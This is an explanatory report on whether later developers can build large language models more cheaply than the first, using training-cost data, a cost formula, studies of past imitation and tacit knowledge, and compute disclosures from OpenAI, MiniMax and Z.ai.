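# Whether a Second Large Language Model Is Easier to Build Than the First, and What Follows for Competition and Diffusion

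## What building a language model involves, and what "second" can mean

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. It takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but other developers have usually released models of similar ability months or years later, sometimes reporting much lower costs. People in the industry have disagreed publicly since at least 2023 about how much of the first builder's cost a later builder has to pay again.

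The first developer to reach a given level of ability is the leader at that level, and any developer that reaches it later is a follower. The frontier is the highest level that any model has reached at a given date, while the public frontier counts only released models. Replication means building a model that matches an earlier one's ability without having its weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so others can have its ability without replicating it. Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first developer to others, whether through replication or open weights.

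### From raw text to a finished model

Building a language model starts with preparing data, which takes more staff time than computing time. Developers gather web pages, computer code and scientific papers, remove duplicates and junk, and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this in unusual detail because the Allen Institute for AI releases its data and code along with its models. The team cleaned a pool of 9 trillion tokens and drew a training mix of 5.9 trillion from it. As part of this work, they wrote new software to find duplicates and converted a large collection of academic PDFs into plain text.

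Developers can't calculate which data mix or network design will work best, so they run trials called ablations. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes the ablations the company's team ran for SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. Many of them used a 1-billion-parameter model and changed one thing at a time. Each of these runs took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips, or under $600 at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. But the team ran more than a hundred ablations, some of them on the full-size model. It found that it could safely discard changes that hurt a small model, but had to test changes that helped one for longer before trusting them at full scale.

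Pretraining is the long run. The model reads the training text and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software then compares this with the token that really follows and adjusts the weights slightly. The usual measure of progress is the loss, which for a text of N tokens is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens).

A lower loss means better prediction. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text, and notes that researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

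Compute, the computing work that goes into training or running a model, is measured in operations (FLOP), chip-hours or dollars. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model shows how the three units relate. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) says that pretraining covered 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters active for each token. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or just under two months on 2,048 H800 chips, and cost $5.3 million at $2 per chip-hour.

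Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training makes it usable. Developers fine-tune the model on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Developers have less theory to guide them here than in pretraining, so Ettinger and colleagues ran the fine-tuning on worked examples at four settings in parallel, on 256 chips each, then evaluated and merged the resulting models. Their reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability.

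Chips also perform fewer operations per hour in post-training than in pretraining. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a much smaller project, puts chip use in post-training well below 10% of the theoretical maximum, because the model has to generate its own text step by step and the chips are often idle. Olmo 3's pretraining reached about 41%. Post-training therefore looks smaller relative to pretraining when measured in FLOP than when measured in dollars.

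| Model and source | Pretraining, with its later data stages | Post-training | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek-AI) | 2.783 million chip-hours | 5,000 chip-hours | $5.576 million |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (Ettinger and colleagues) | about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips | about 9 days | $2.75 million |
| EngGPT2 (*EngGPT2*) | about 247,000 chip-hours | about 4,000 chip-hours | €500,000 |

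DeepSeek's 5,000 hours look small partly because the company used distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Those outputs came from its own R1 series, and the table does not include the resources used to build R1.

Developers evaluate models throughout the process, using test scores to choose among trials and to decide when a stage is finished. Evaluation becomes expensive in the later stages because reasoning models write long answers, and the chips that generate them cost money.

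Research staff are also a major cost. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated the full development cost of four models from 2020 to 2023, including GPT-3 and GPT-4. With equity counted as part of staff pay, research staff accounted for 29–49% of the total, computing hardware for 47–65%, and energy for 2–6%.

Published costs usually cover only the final training run, which is the pretraining and post-training that produce the released model. All other research compute counts as exploration, including trial runs, failed ideas, synthetic data and models that never ship. DeepSeek-AI states that its $5.576 million figure excludes earlier research and ablations. The Olmo figure has a similar gap, because the team worked out its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before the 56 days began. The boundary is slightly blurred,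 since three of the four parallel post-training settings could count as exploration, but the omission is substantial. Epoch AI, a research group, compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai and found that final runs were a small share of research compute at all three.

### Three claims about a second model

The claim that the second model is easier to build may mean that a developer's own next model is easier, that another developer can later match the first model at lower cost, or that another developer can catch up with the current leader at lower cost. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

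Few dispute that a developer's next model benefits from its last one. The staff have done it before, and they can reuse the code and much of the data. Olmo 3 kept Olmo 2's tokenizer and largely the same settings, and DeepSeek-V3 reused two main design features that the company had already validated in V2. But Hugging Face, which had a working recipe from its previous model of 1.7 billion parameters, still had to recheck everything at 3 billion. Experience also doesn't make successive frontier models cheap, because developers make each one more ambitious. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of final training runs for frontier models grew about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2023. The dispute over imitation concerns the two remaining claims, which involve two different developers.

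Replication has a fixed target, so a follower can try to match a 2024 model's ability in 2025 or 2027, whenever the price suits it. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) gives a commonly used example: DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed comparably or worse, took 30.84 million on better chips. The models were released about five months apart, and waiting alone cannot explain this elevenfold difference, since at that pace the compute required would fall several hundredfold in a year. The two companies made different design choices. DeepSeek's network uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so it takes much less compute to train than Meta's, which uses all of them. The comparison also covers only the final training runs.

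Catching up with the current leader is harder to define, because the leader keeps improving. People measure the gap in two ways. The calendar lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. If a follower reaches in December the level the leader had in May, it is seven months behind. The catch-up time is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped improving. The two measures can differ widely. If the leader has made fast progress since May, or has far more chips, a follower with a calendar lag of seven months may need well over seven months to catch up.

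A follower can thus replicate old models at ever lower cost and still never catch up with the leaders. Epoch AI doubts that copying much helps developers with little compute catch those with a lot, in part because the leaders can copy too, especially when a follower publishes its weights. Researchers also move in both directions between leaders and followers.

### Two statements from 2023

In June 2023 an Indian venture capitalist asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether three skilled engineers with $10 million could build something substantial in AI. Altman answered that "it's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that others adapt to many uses, but added that it was the investor's job to try anyway. Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman said startups with only $10 million were 'totally hopeless'* (2025) returned to the exchange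 after DeepSeek's success and judged that the remark had aged badly, given DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost. The two figures aren't comparable, because the investor had asked about a team's whole budget, while $5.6 million covers only one final training run by a company with years of research behind it. DeepSeek's result is therefore stronger evidence against Altman's general suggestion that newcomers can't compete than against his answer about a team with $10 million.

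A month earlier, Patel and Ahmad (2023) had published the opposite view, a leaked memo by a Google researcher, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They verified that the memo was genuine but said they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named the writer as Luke Sernau, an engineer who had posted the memo on an internal system in early April. In business, a moat is a lasting advantage that keeps rivals out. Sernau argued that Google had "no secret sauce", and that outsiders with $100 and a 13-billion-parameter model were doing things that Google struggled to do with $10 million and a 540-billion-parameter model.

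Most of his examples were derived from LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights leaked in March 2023. Within weeks, outsiders were fine-tuning it on single machines with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Vicuna, a chatbot that a group of universities built on LLaMA, cost $300 to train on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. One test put it level with Google's chatbot, but Sernau himself called that test suspect. None of this work on LLaMA is replication, since Meta had already paid for the pretraining. The memo does list a model that the chip company Cerebras trained from scratch, but the comparison there was with GPT-3, which was almost three years old by then.

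So Altman was talking mostly about pretraining on a small budget, and Sernau mostly about what people can do once somebody else has pretrained a model. But one of Sernau's arguments also applies to developers who build from scratch. He wrote that researchers were leaving Google for other companies all the time, so Google should assume that those companies knew everything it knew. Economists call it a spillover when knowledge that one developer has paid for lowers another's costs. Departing staff can also carry tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire by doing and find hard to write down.

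### A cost identity

A simple piece of bookkeeping keeps these effects apart. Let X be what the leader spends on exploration and R what it spends on the final run. The leader pays

X + R,

and a follower that reaches the same level t years later pays

(1 − s)X + R/gᵗ.

Here s is the share of the leader's exploration that the follower can skip, between 0 and 1. The training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls each year by a factor of g, the catch-up rate. If g is 3, a run that needed 900 chips for a month needs 300 a year later and 100 the year after that.

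Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader spends $80 million on exploration and $20 million on the final run, that s is one half and that g is 3. A follower one year behind pays $40 million plus $6.7 million. Waiting another year saves it only $4.4 million, because the final run is already a small part of its cost. If s were 0.9, the follower one year behind would pay under $15 million. However long it waits, its cost in this formula never drops below (1 − s)X. If the leader had instead spent $20 million on exploration and $80 million on the final run, waiting would save the follower much more.

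The identity also shows why catching the leader differs from replication. A follower that wants to match the newest model immediately has a t close to zero, so it must spend nearly the full R and can save only on exploration.

Both X and s are hard to observe. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should see how frontier labs allocate their compute, which few outsiders can see now. But leading developers act as if s were well above zero. Anthropic let METR examine its research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

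The formula leaves out the costs of staff, data licences and serving users, which takes additional chips. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, compared with a reported $4.1 billion for training models. The formula also prices chips as if developers rented them by the hour, but a follower that cannot rent a large cluster would have to pay the purchase price. Cottier and colleagues estimated that GPT-4's final run used up $40 million worth of hardware and energy, but that the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

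The terms s and g are also not fully independent. When a leader publishes a more efficient training method, the follower doesn't have to search for it, which raises s, and its final run is cheaper, which raises g. Distillation can likewise replace both experiments and training compute. Anyone who estimates s and g separately and multiplies the savings together therefore risks counting the same discovery twice. The formula also understates the savings in one respect, because better methods make trial runs cheaper too and it leaves that out. And g is only available to a developer that knows the newer methods, since finding them independently adds to exploration spending.

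## What imitation has cost in earlier technologies

Economists have long measured how much of an innovator's cost an imitator has to pay again. In the best-known study, *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), the American economists Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner compared what innovators and imitators spent on the same products. Sociologists of science have studied imitation by following laboratories as they tried to repeat each other's work.

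### The cost of copying 48 products

The 1981 study covered 48 new products from large firms in the north-eastern United States: 19 from chemicals, 16 from drugs, 10 from electronics and 3 from machinery. Mansfield explains in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that the cost of imitation included everything needed to develop the copy and bring it to market, from applied research and prototypes to factory equipment and the start of marketing. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. Rivals had already copied 34 of the products. For the other 14, the figures are the innovating firms' own estimates.

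The ratio varied a great deal from product to product. Nishimura (2018), in *コピーの実態*, a Japanese review of research on copying, reproduces the distribution:

| Imitator's cost as a share of the innovator's | All products | Cost the innovator under $1 million | Cost the innovator $1 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 20% to under 40% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 40% to under 60% | 9 | 5 | 4 |
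| 60% to under 80% | 13 | 6 | 7 |
| 80% to under 100% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 100% or more | 7 | 2 | 5 |

The second builder saved nothing on seven of the products, even though the copies were no better than the originals. Mansfield says that in many of these cases the innovator had a technical edge over its rivals, often because of know-how gained from long experience with related products. Patents don't disclose such know-how, and outsiders can't easily get it, at least for a while.

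Patents made less difference. The firms estimated that patents had raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11% overall, about 30% for prescription drugs, and 7% for electronics and machinery. For two unpatented products, they thought a patent would have made copying cheaper, because the application would have revealed what the firm was keeping secret. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

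The time ratio counts the imitator's time from the start of its own research. If an innovator took two years and a rival started work on launch day, a ratio of 0.7 would put the copy on the market about 17 months later. But rivals often start sooner. In a 1985 survey of 100 firms, which Nishimura summarises, Mansfield found that news of a decision to develop a new product or process typically reached competitors within 12 to 18 months, and in a fifth of cases within six. News of products leaked more readily than news of production processes.

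One result from the 1981 study bears directly on the cost identity. The larger the share of the innovator's spending that had gone into applied research, the cheaper the product was to copy. Nishimura gives the size of the effect as −0.684, or roughly 0.7 percentage points off the imitator's cost ratio for each extra percentage point of research. The identity predicts a pattern of this kind. If x is exploration's share of the leader's cost, X/(X + R), then a follower that doesn't wait pays

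1 − s·x

times what the leader paid, so each extra point of exploration lowers the ratio by s points. On that reading, imitators in these four industries skipped about two-thirds of the innovator's applied research. This is only a rough translation, because applied research and exploration are different categories, and 48 products are a small sample. The same analysis found that copying cost about 31 percentage points more when the product needed clinical trials for the US drug regulator. An imitator has to pay for trials like these however much it knows, and the same is true of a final training run.

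These averages are an imperfect guide to language models. They cover whole projects, including factories and marketing, so they can't be compared with the published cost of a final training run. The sample also leaves out firms that tried to copy a product and failed. And the products were mostly chemicals and drugs from the 1960s and 1970s, whose makers saw nothing like the yearly fall in the compute needed for training. The spread in costs is probably a better guide than the 65% average, because even within one industry, some imitators paid under a fifth of the original cost and others paid all of it.

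### Transferring a technology with its owner's help

An imitator usually works against the innovator's wishes. The economist David Teece studied a friendlier case, in which a multinational company transfers technology it already uses to a plant in another country. *Technology transfer by multinational firms* (Teece, 1977) measures the cost of transfer by the value of the resources needed to make the technology work at the new site. Teece intended this to indicate how hard it is to move know-how between plants. Under this measure, moving know-how costs money even within one company, whereas simple economic models often assume that anyone can reproduce information for almost nothing.

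Teece's *Time-Cost Tradeoffs*, from the same year, used data on 20 international projects to estimate how much more a company pays to finish a new plant sooner. The cost of hurrying rose more steeply for large projects and for technologies that nobody had yet commercialised. Matching the newest language model is also a large project, and its technology has only just been shown to work, so a follower that rushes may pay extra for haste as well as giving up the savings from waiting.

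In Teece's projects, unlike in most language model replication, the owner of the technology wanted the transfer to succeed. The projects are more like a developer starting a second training site than a rival working from published reports, who would normally expect to pay more.

### Lasers that would not lase

Know-how is expensive to transfer partly because some of it is tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the sociologists Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, who contrast tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which can be conveyed in documents. Their definition of tacit knowledge includes knowledge that has not yet been written down as well as knowledge that perhaps cannot be.

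The classic case study is Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed seven British laboratories that had built, or were trying to build, the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. The device was small, and the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000. Someone who had already made the simpler version could make another in a few days.

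Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked there. Of the twelve main transfers of information he traced, four involved a person moving for a longer period. Whether the teacher had built one also mattered. Twice, people told him of failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never made the laser work.

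In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins later described one of the details that the papers left out. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long wire had too much inductance (resistance to sudden changes in current). Anyone who had visited a working laboratory would build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but someone with only a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would fail because the wire was too long.

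The experts didn't always know what mattered, either. One laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do this found it impossible. But another British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

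It is less clear how much of this knowledge was tacit in the strict sense. The length of a wire is easy to write down once someone realises that it matters. Some of the scientists also held things back on purpose. One said that he had told the truth, "but not the whole truth", and a member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article never contained enough for others to repeat the work. Secrecy and tacit knowledge are hard to tell apart from outside, but a departing employee can reveal a secret in an afternoon, while a skill may take months to teach. Collins also conceded that he had picked a field unusually well suited to his argument. A British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version, so strong groups could work out most of it themselves.

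Later evidence is mixed. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, reported that Western scientists did not manage to repeat Russian measurements on sapphire crystals until 1999, 20 years after the originals, and attributed at least some of the delay to tacit knowledge. Pinch (2013) questioned some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he drew from them. Zander and Kogut's 1995 study of 35 major Swedish innovations, which Nishimura reviews, found that knowledge moved faster inside a company when it was easy to write down and teach, but that neither quality had a statistically significant effect on how fast competitors copied the innovation. The result counts against using tacit knowledge as a general explanation for slow imitation, though 35 cases may be too few to detect a modest effect.

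### Nuclear weapons as a test case

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues from the historical record and designers' recollections that designing nuclear weapons depends on skills that pass from person to person. It concludes that if a whole generation stopped designing nuclear weapons, they would in a qualified sense be uninvented, and anyone who started again would partly have to reinvent them.

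Their account in The Independent of the first atomic bomb shows how badly even experts can misjudge the practical work. The physicists of the Manhattan Project first thought the hard part would be producing the uranium or plutonium. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

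Later programmes started with more information and still took years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, although its spies had obtained details of the American design. Britain followed in 1952, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. These delays don't show how much tacit knowledge mattered, because both countries also had to produce plutonium. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis treats the importance of tacit knowledge as an open question and lists many other things a country needs, including nuclear material, computing power, money and institutions able to run a large construction project.

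The parallel with language models is closest here. A large training run also needs scarce equipment and a big organisation, and a follower can be late because it lacks chips, however much its staff know. The idea of uninvention applies less well. Many developers are training models all the time, so the skills won't be lost soon. A finished model is also a file, and people who have a copy can run it without knowing how its makers trained it.

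### Why imitators need research of their own

Collins noticed that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal turned this kind of observation into a general theory in 1989 and 1990. They called a firm's ability to recognise, take in and apply useful outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. This ability depends on what the firm already knows, and the firm gets much of that knowledge by doing research. Research spending therefore helps a firm use other people's discoveries as well as make its own.

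Mansfield reached a similar view from studies of how technologies spread. Firms that spent heavily on research tended to be quick to adopt technology developed elsewhere, and countries that spent heavily in an industry were relatively quick to make its new products even when they hadn't invented them. He described research as a window on the outside world. But heavy spenders may also be richer or better managed, so the correlation doesn't prove that research made them faster.

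In the cost identity, absorptive capacity means that s differs between followers. The invented leader spent $80 million on exploration. A newcomer that can use little of what others have found might skip 20% of that and pay $64 million, while an experienced developer might skip 60% and pay $32 million. The experienced developer's earlier research made the larger saving on its second model possible. Cohen and Levinthal's argument therefore applies well to language models, and it is a reason not to treat one company's low cost as the price of entry for everyone.

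### What changes when the product is software

Some of the obstacles in these older cases hardly exist in software. A training program is the same on every machine, so copying it avoids physical errors such as a wire of the wrong length. A developer can also see the loss during a run and test the model soon after it ends, whereas a drug company may wait years for trial results.

Fast checking is of limited help, though, because it can reveal a failure without revealing the cause. The laboratories in Collins's study also knew at once when a laser didn't work, but they didn't know why. Developers of language models can often look for the cause cheaply, as Hugging Face did with its small ablation runs. But some problems appear only at full size, where a single run can cost millions of dollars, and a recipe that worked on one cluster may cause problems on another. Experience of such failures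 is valuable, and much of it is never published.

Detailed instructions, such as Olmo 3's released code and Hugging Face's playbook, can close part of the gap. The laser builders eventually had something similar, an article with scale drawings, photographs and manufacturers' part numbers. Collins reports that when an American university laboratory set out to follow it, the laboratory first telephoned the article's authors to ask whether the tolerances were correct. After the call, it decided to use graphite for the electrodes instead of aluminium.

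## The experiments a follower can skip, and how know-how reaches it

In Mansfield's sample, products were cheaper to copy when research made up a larger share of their original cost. If the same pattern holds for language models, they should be unusually cheap to copy, because most of the compute their developers pay for goes to exploration. How much of that exploration a follower can skip depends on what it learns from the leader.

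### How research compute divides

MiniMax and Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and their listing documents disclosed how much each had spent on compute for research and development (R&D). In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated what training the companies' released models had cost and compared that with the disclosed totals.

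A company pays for a model's training some months before releasing it, so Denain and Wu shifted the two periods by a quarter. They set MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 against the models it released in 2025. For Z.ai they used spending from July 2024 to June 2025 and releases from October 2024 to September 2025. They then turned each model's training compute into dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

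Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical peak speed that it achieves in practice. An H800 chip peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilisation takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, or $2.2 million at $2 an hour. But Denain and Wu had to allow for pretraining utilisation between 15% and 35% and hourly prices between $1.50 and $3. The same run costs $1.2 million with the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $5.6 million with the lowest utilisation and highest price. Their simulation drew 50,000 combinations and applied each one to all the models, so the errors don't cancel out between models. The cost of reinforcement learning is even harder to estimate, and their main text and appendix give different ranges for its utilisation.

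The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate, based on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. According to these reports, OpenAI was spending $3 billion on training compute that year, plus $1 billion on research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubles the research figure and brings the total to $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion, and final runs would make up about 8% of it instead of nearly 10%.

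GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the cost of the final runs. Epoch AI assumed that the model trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and multiplying the high ends gives almost $1.2 billion.

On these estimates, final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, with wide error bars on all three. MiniMax's share is higher largely because of Hailuo 02, a video generator whose training cost Denain and Wu estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This figure understates the share for the company's other models, because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its experiments in the total. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If it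 also used 32.7% of the R&D compute, the share for the other models would be about 18%.

Z.ai's share may be slightly too high, because its disclosed total covers only compute bought from other companies, not its own hardware. The shares also measure dollars, and experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do, so exploration probably accounts for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

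Anthropic's listing documents from late 2026 show a much larger total, $8.9 billion for compute in the first half of the year (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Most of it went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. These figures don't separate final runs from exploration, but if final runs took a tenth of R&D compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic spent at least $4 billion on exploration in those six months.

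The split can also change quickly. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the share spent on exploration probably grew. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI then committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the 2024 split dates from when the company was much smaller.

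Growth in spending also makes the matching of periods less reliable. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's spending triples each year, so shifting the spending period by one quarter changes the total by about 30%. Some of what OpenAI spent on experiments in 2024 must also have gone towards models it released later.

### What the split suggests about s

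OpenAI spent about $9.40 on exploration for every dollar it spent on final training runs. A follower that tried to build the same models without waiting would pay about 55% of OpenAI's compute bill if it could skip half of that exploration, and about 19% if it could skip 90%.

The followers' own spending offers a rough way to estimate s, the share they did skip. In the cost identity, a follower's exploration per dollar of final run is

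(1 − s) × gᵗ × X/R,

where X/R is the leader's ratio of 9.4. The factor gᵗ appears because waiting makes the follower's final run cheaper, which raises the ratio. If waiting makes experiments cheaper at the same rate, gᵗ drops out. The table gives s under both assumptions, with a threefold fall in cost in the last column.

| Company | Final runs' share | Exploration per $1 of final run | s if experiments got cheaper too | s if only final runs got cheaper |
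|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (the leader) | 9.6% | $9.4 | – | – |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $3.4 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| MiniMax without Hailuo | 12.2% | $7.2 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $7.1 | 0.24 | 0.75 |

So the same disclosures are consistent with a follower that skipped a quarter of the leader's exploration and with one that skipped almost nine-tenths. Uncertainty in the shares widens the range further. At the ends of the interval for MiniMax without Hailuo, exploration per dollar of final run is $14.6 and $3.3, which gives a range for s of −0.55 to 0.65 in the fourth column. A negative value would mean that MiniMax explored more than OpenAI in proportion to its final runs.

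More precise figures for these three companies would not solve the problem, because the ratio may not measure skipped experiments at all. A follower that saves $50 million by copying a method can spend it on experiments of its own, and its ratio will look just like OpenAI's. Comparing dollars gives a very different answer, but not a better one. MiniMax spent about $109 million on exploration, or 2.4% of what OpenAI spent, which would put s near 0.98 if MiniMax had matched everything OpenAI built, but it had not.

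Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to put more of their compute into final runs, since they have fewer open questions to test. MiniMax fitted this prediction and Z.ai didn't clearly fit it, but Denain and Wu drew no firm conclusion from three companies. Both followers still spent several times more on exploration than on final runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that what the followers learned from others didn't replace their own research, as one would expect from the absorptive capacity argument.

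### How know-how travels

Software progress depends on researchers to supply ideas and on compute to test them, as Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). He uses a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With these exponents, a follower with as much research labour as the leader but a tenth of the R&D compute would progress about 35% as fast on its own. The exponents are assumptions, but such a follower clearly needs many outside results to keep pace.

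Published papers let a follower skip some experiments. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models of different sizes to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. They concluded that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, and that most large models of the time had been trained on far too little text. Any developer could apply the rule without training the 400 models.

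DeepSeek's GRPO, a method for reinforcement learning, is a more recent example. The model answers the same question several times, and training rewards each answer according to how far its score r lies above or below the group's average:

advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

GRPO removes the second network that an older method trained to estimate how good an answer ought to be. The change can be explained in a page, and a follower that reads that page can skip the experiments needed to find the idea and use less compute.

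Papers usually leave out failed experiments. This matters little to a follower that copies the published design exactly, since it never tries the versions that failed, but followers rarely copy exactly because their chips, data and intended model size differ. Each change may lead them into a problem that the leader has already met but never described. Open recipes such as Olmo 3's code and Hugging Face's playbook help more because they document failed attempts and settings as well as results. However, they come from work on models well below the frontier, so they don't cover problems that appear only in the largest runs.

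An open-weight model gives a follower its exact design, including the number and size of its layers. The follower can copy that design or use the finished model as a benchmark for its own. It can't learn from the weights what data the developer trained on, in what order the developer used it, or which runs failed. The weights are therefore more useful for running or adapting the model than for training a better one.

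How much reaches followers this way depends on what companies choose to release, and those choices change. Baidu was committed to closed models until it released ERNIE 4.5 with open weights, citing DeepSeek as a motive. In April 2026, Epoch AI noted that Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

Researchers who change employers can bring knowledge that the papers omit. Someone who has spent two years on pretraining knows which ideas failed, which measurements give early warning of a bad run, and which published methods the old employer didn't bother to use. If exploration is nine-tenths of R&D compute, much of what the leader bought is knowledge of this kind. But one person has usually worked on only one part of the system, and leaves behind the code, the data and the colleagues who knew the rest. The knowledge also goes out of date as the old employer's methods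 change.

Some researchers have left OpenAI for Mistral AI, a French developer with much less compute, but richer companies can also afford to hire researchers away from followers. Epoch AI puts junior research pay at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Allowing for the lower cost of living in China, the American companies still pay about twice as much. Epoch AI suspects that pay is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

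Followers can also work backwards from a model's behaviour. A small model generates text faster than a large one on the same chips, so the speed of a service is a clue to the model's size. Epoch AI suggested on this basis that OpenAI's "mini" models have several times fewer parameters than the models they derive from. Other analysts look for words and phrases that a model uses unusually often, and compare them with those of other developers' models to guess whose outputs it was trained on.

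Such clues narrow the possibilities but don't reveal the method, because many training recipes could produce the same speed or turns of phrase. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude in one test, which could mean that Z.ai had trained it on Claude's outputs. Denain and Wu gave this little weight, because the web is full of AI-written text that could have had the same effect. A follower can learn much more by training directly on a leader's outputs, because distillation transfers some of the ability even if nobody at the follower understands how the leader produced it.

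### Knowing that it can be done

Sometimes a follower learns only that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this with the four-minute mile, which many runners considered out of reach until Roger Bannister ran it in 1954 and others soon followed. Once one laboratory has a breakthrough, others know the effort can succeed and assign their own researchers to it.

Suppose a developer could test ten approaches at $1 million each and thinks there is a 30% chance that one of them works. It tests them in random order and stops when it finds the one that works. The search costs $5.5 million on average if one works and $10 million if none does, so the overall average is $8.65 million for a 30% chance of success, or about $29 million per success. A follower that knows one of the ten works, but not which, pays $5.5 million on average. If it also knows which one works, it pays $1 million.

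Most of the saving in this example comes from the news that the project can succeed. But that result depends heavily on how doubtful the project was. If the developer had been 90% sure of success from the start, its search would have cost $6.6 million per success, and the news would save a follower only about $1 million. The news is therefore worth more after a surprising breakthrough than after the leader has built a larger version of a known design.

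Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, were closer to a surprise. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024 without publishing the training method. Several developers released their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI also reports hearsay that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of the announcement. OpenAI had probably finished the work well before announcing it, so the true lag was longer than the dates suggest.

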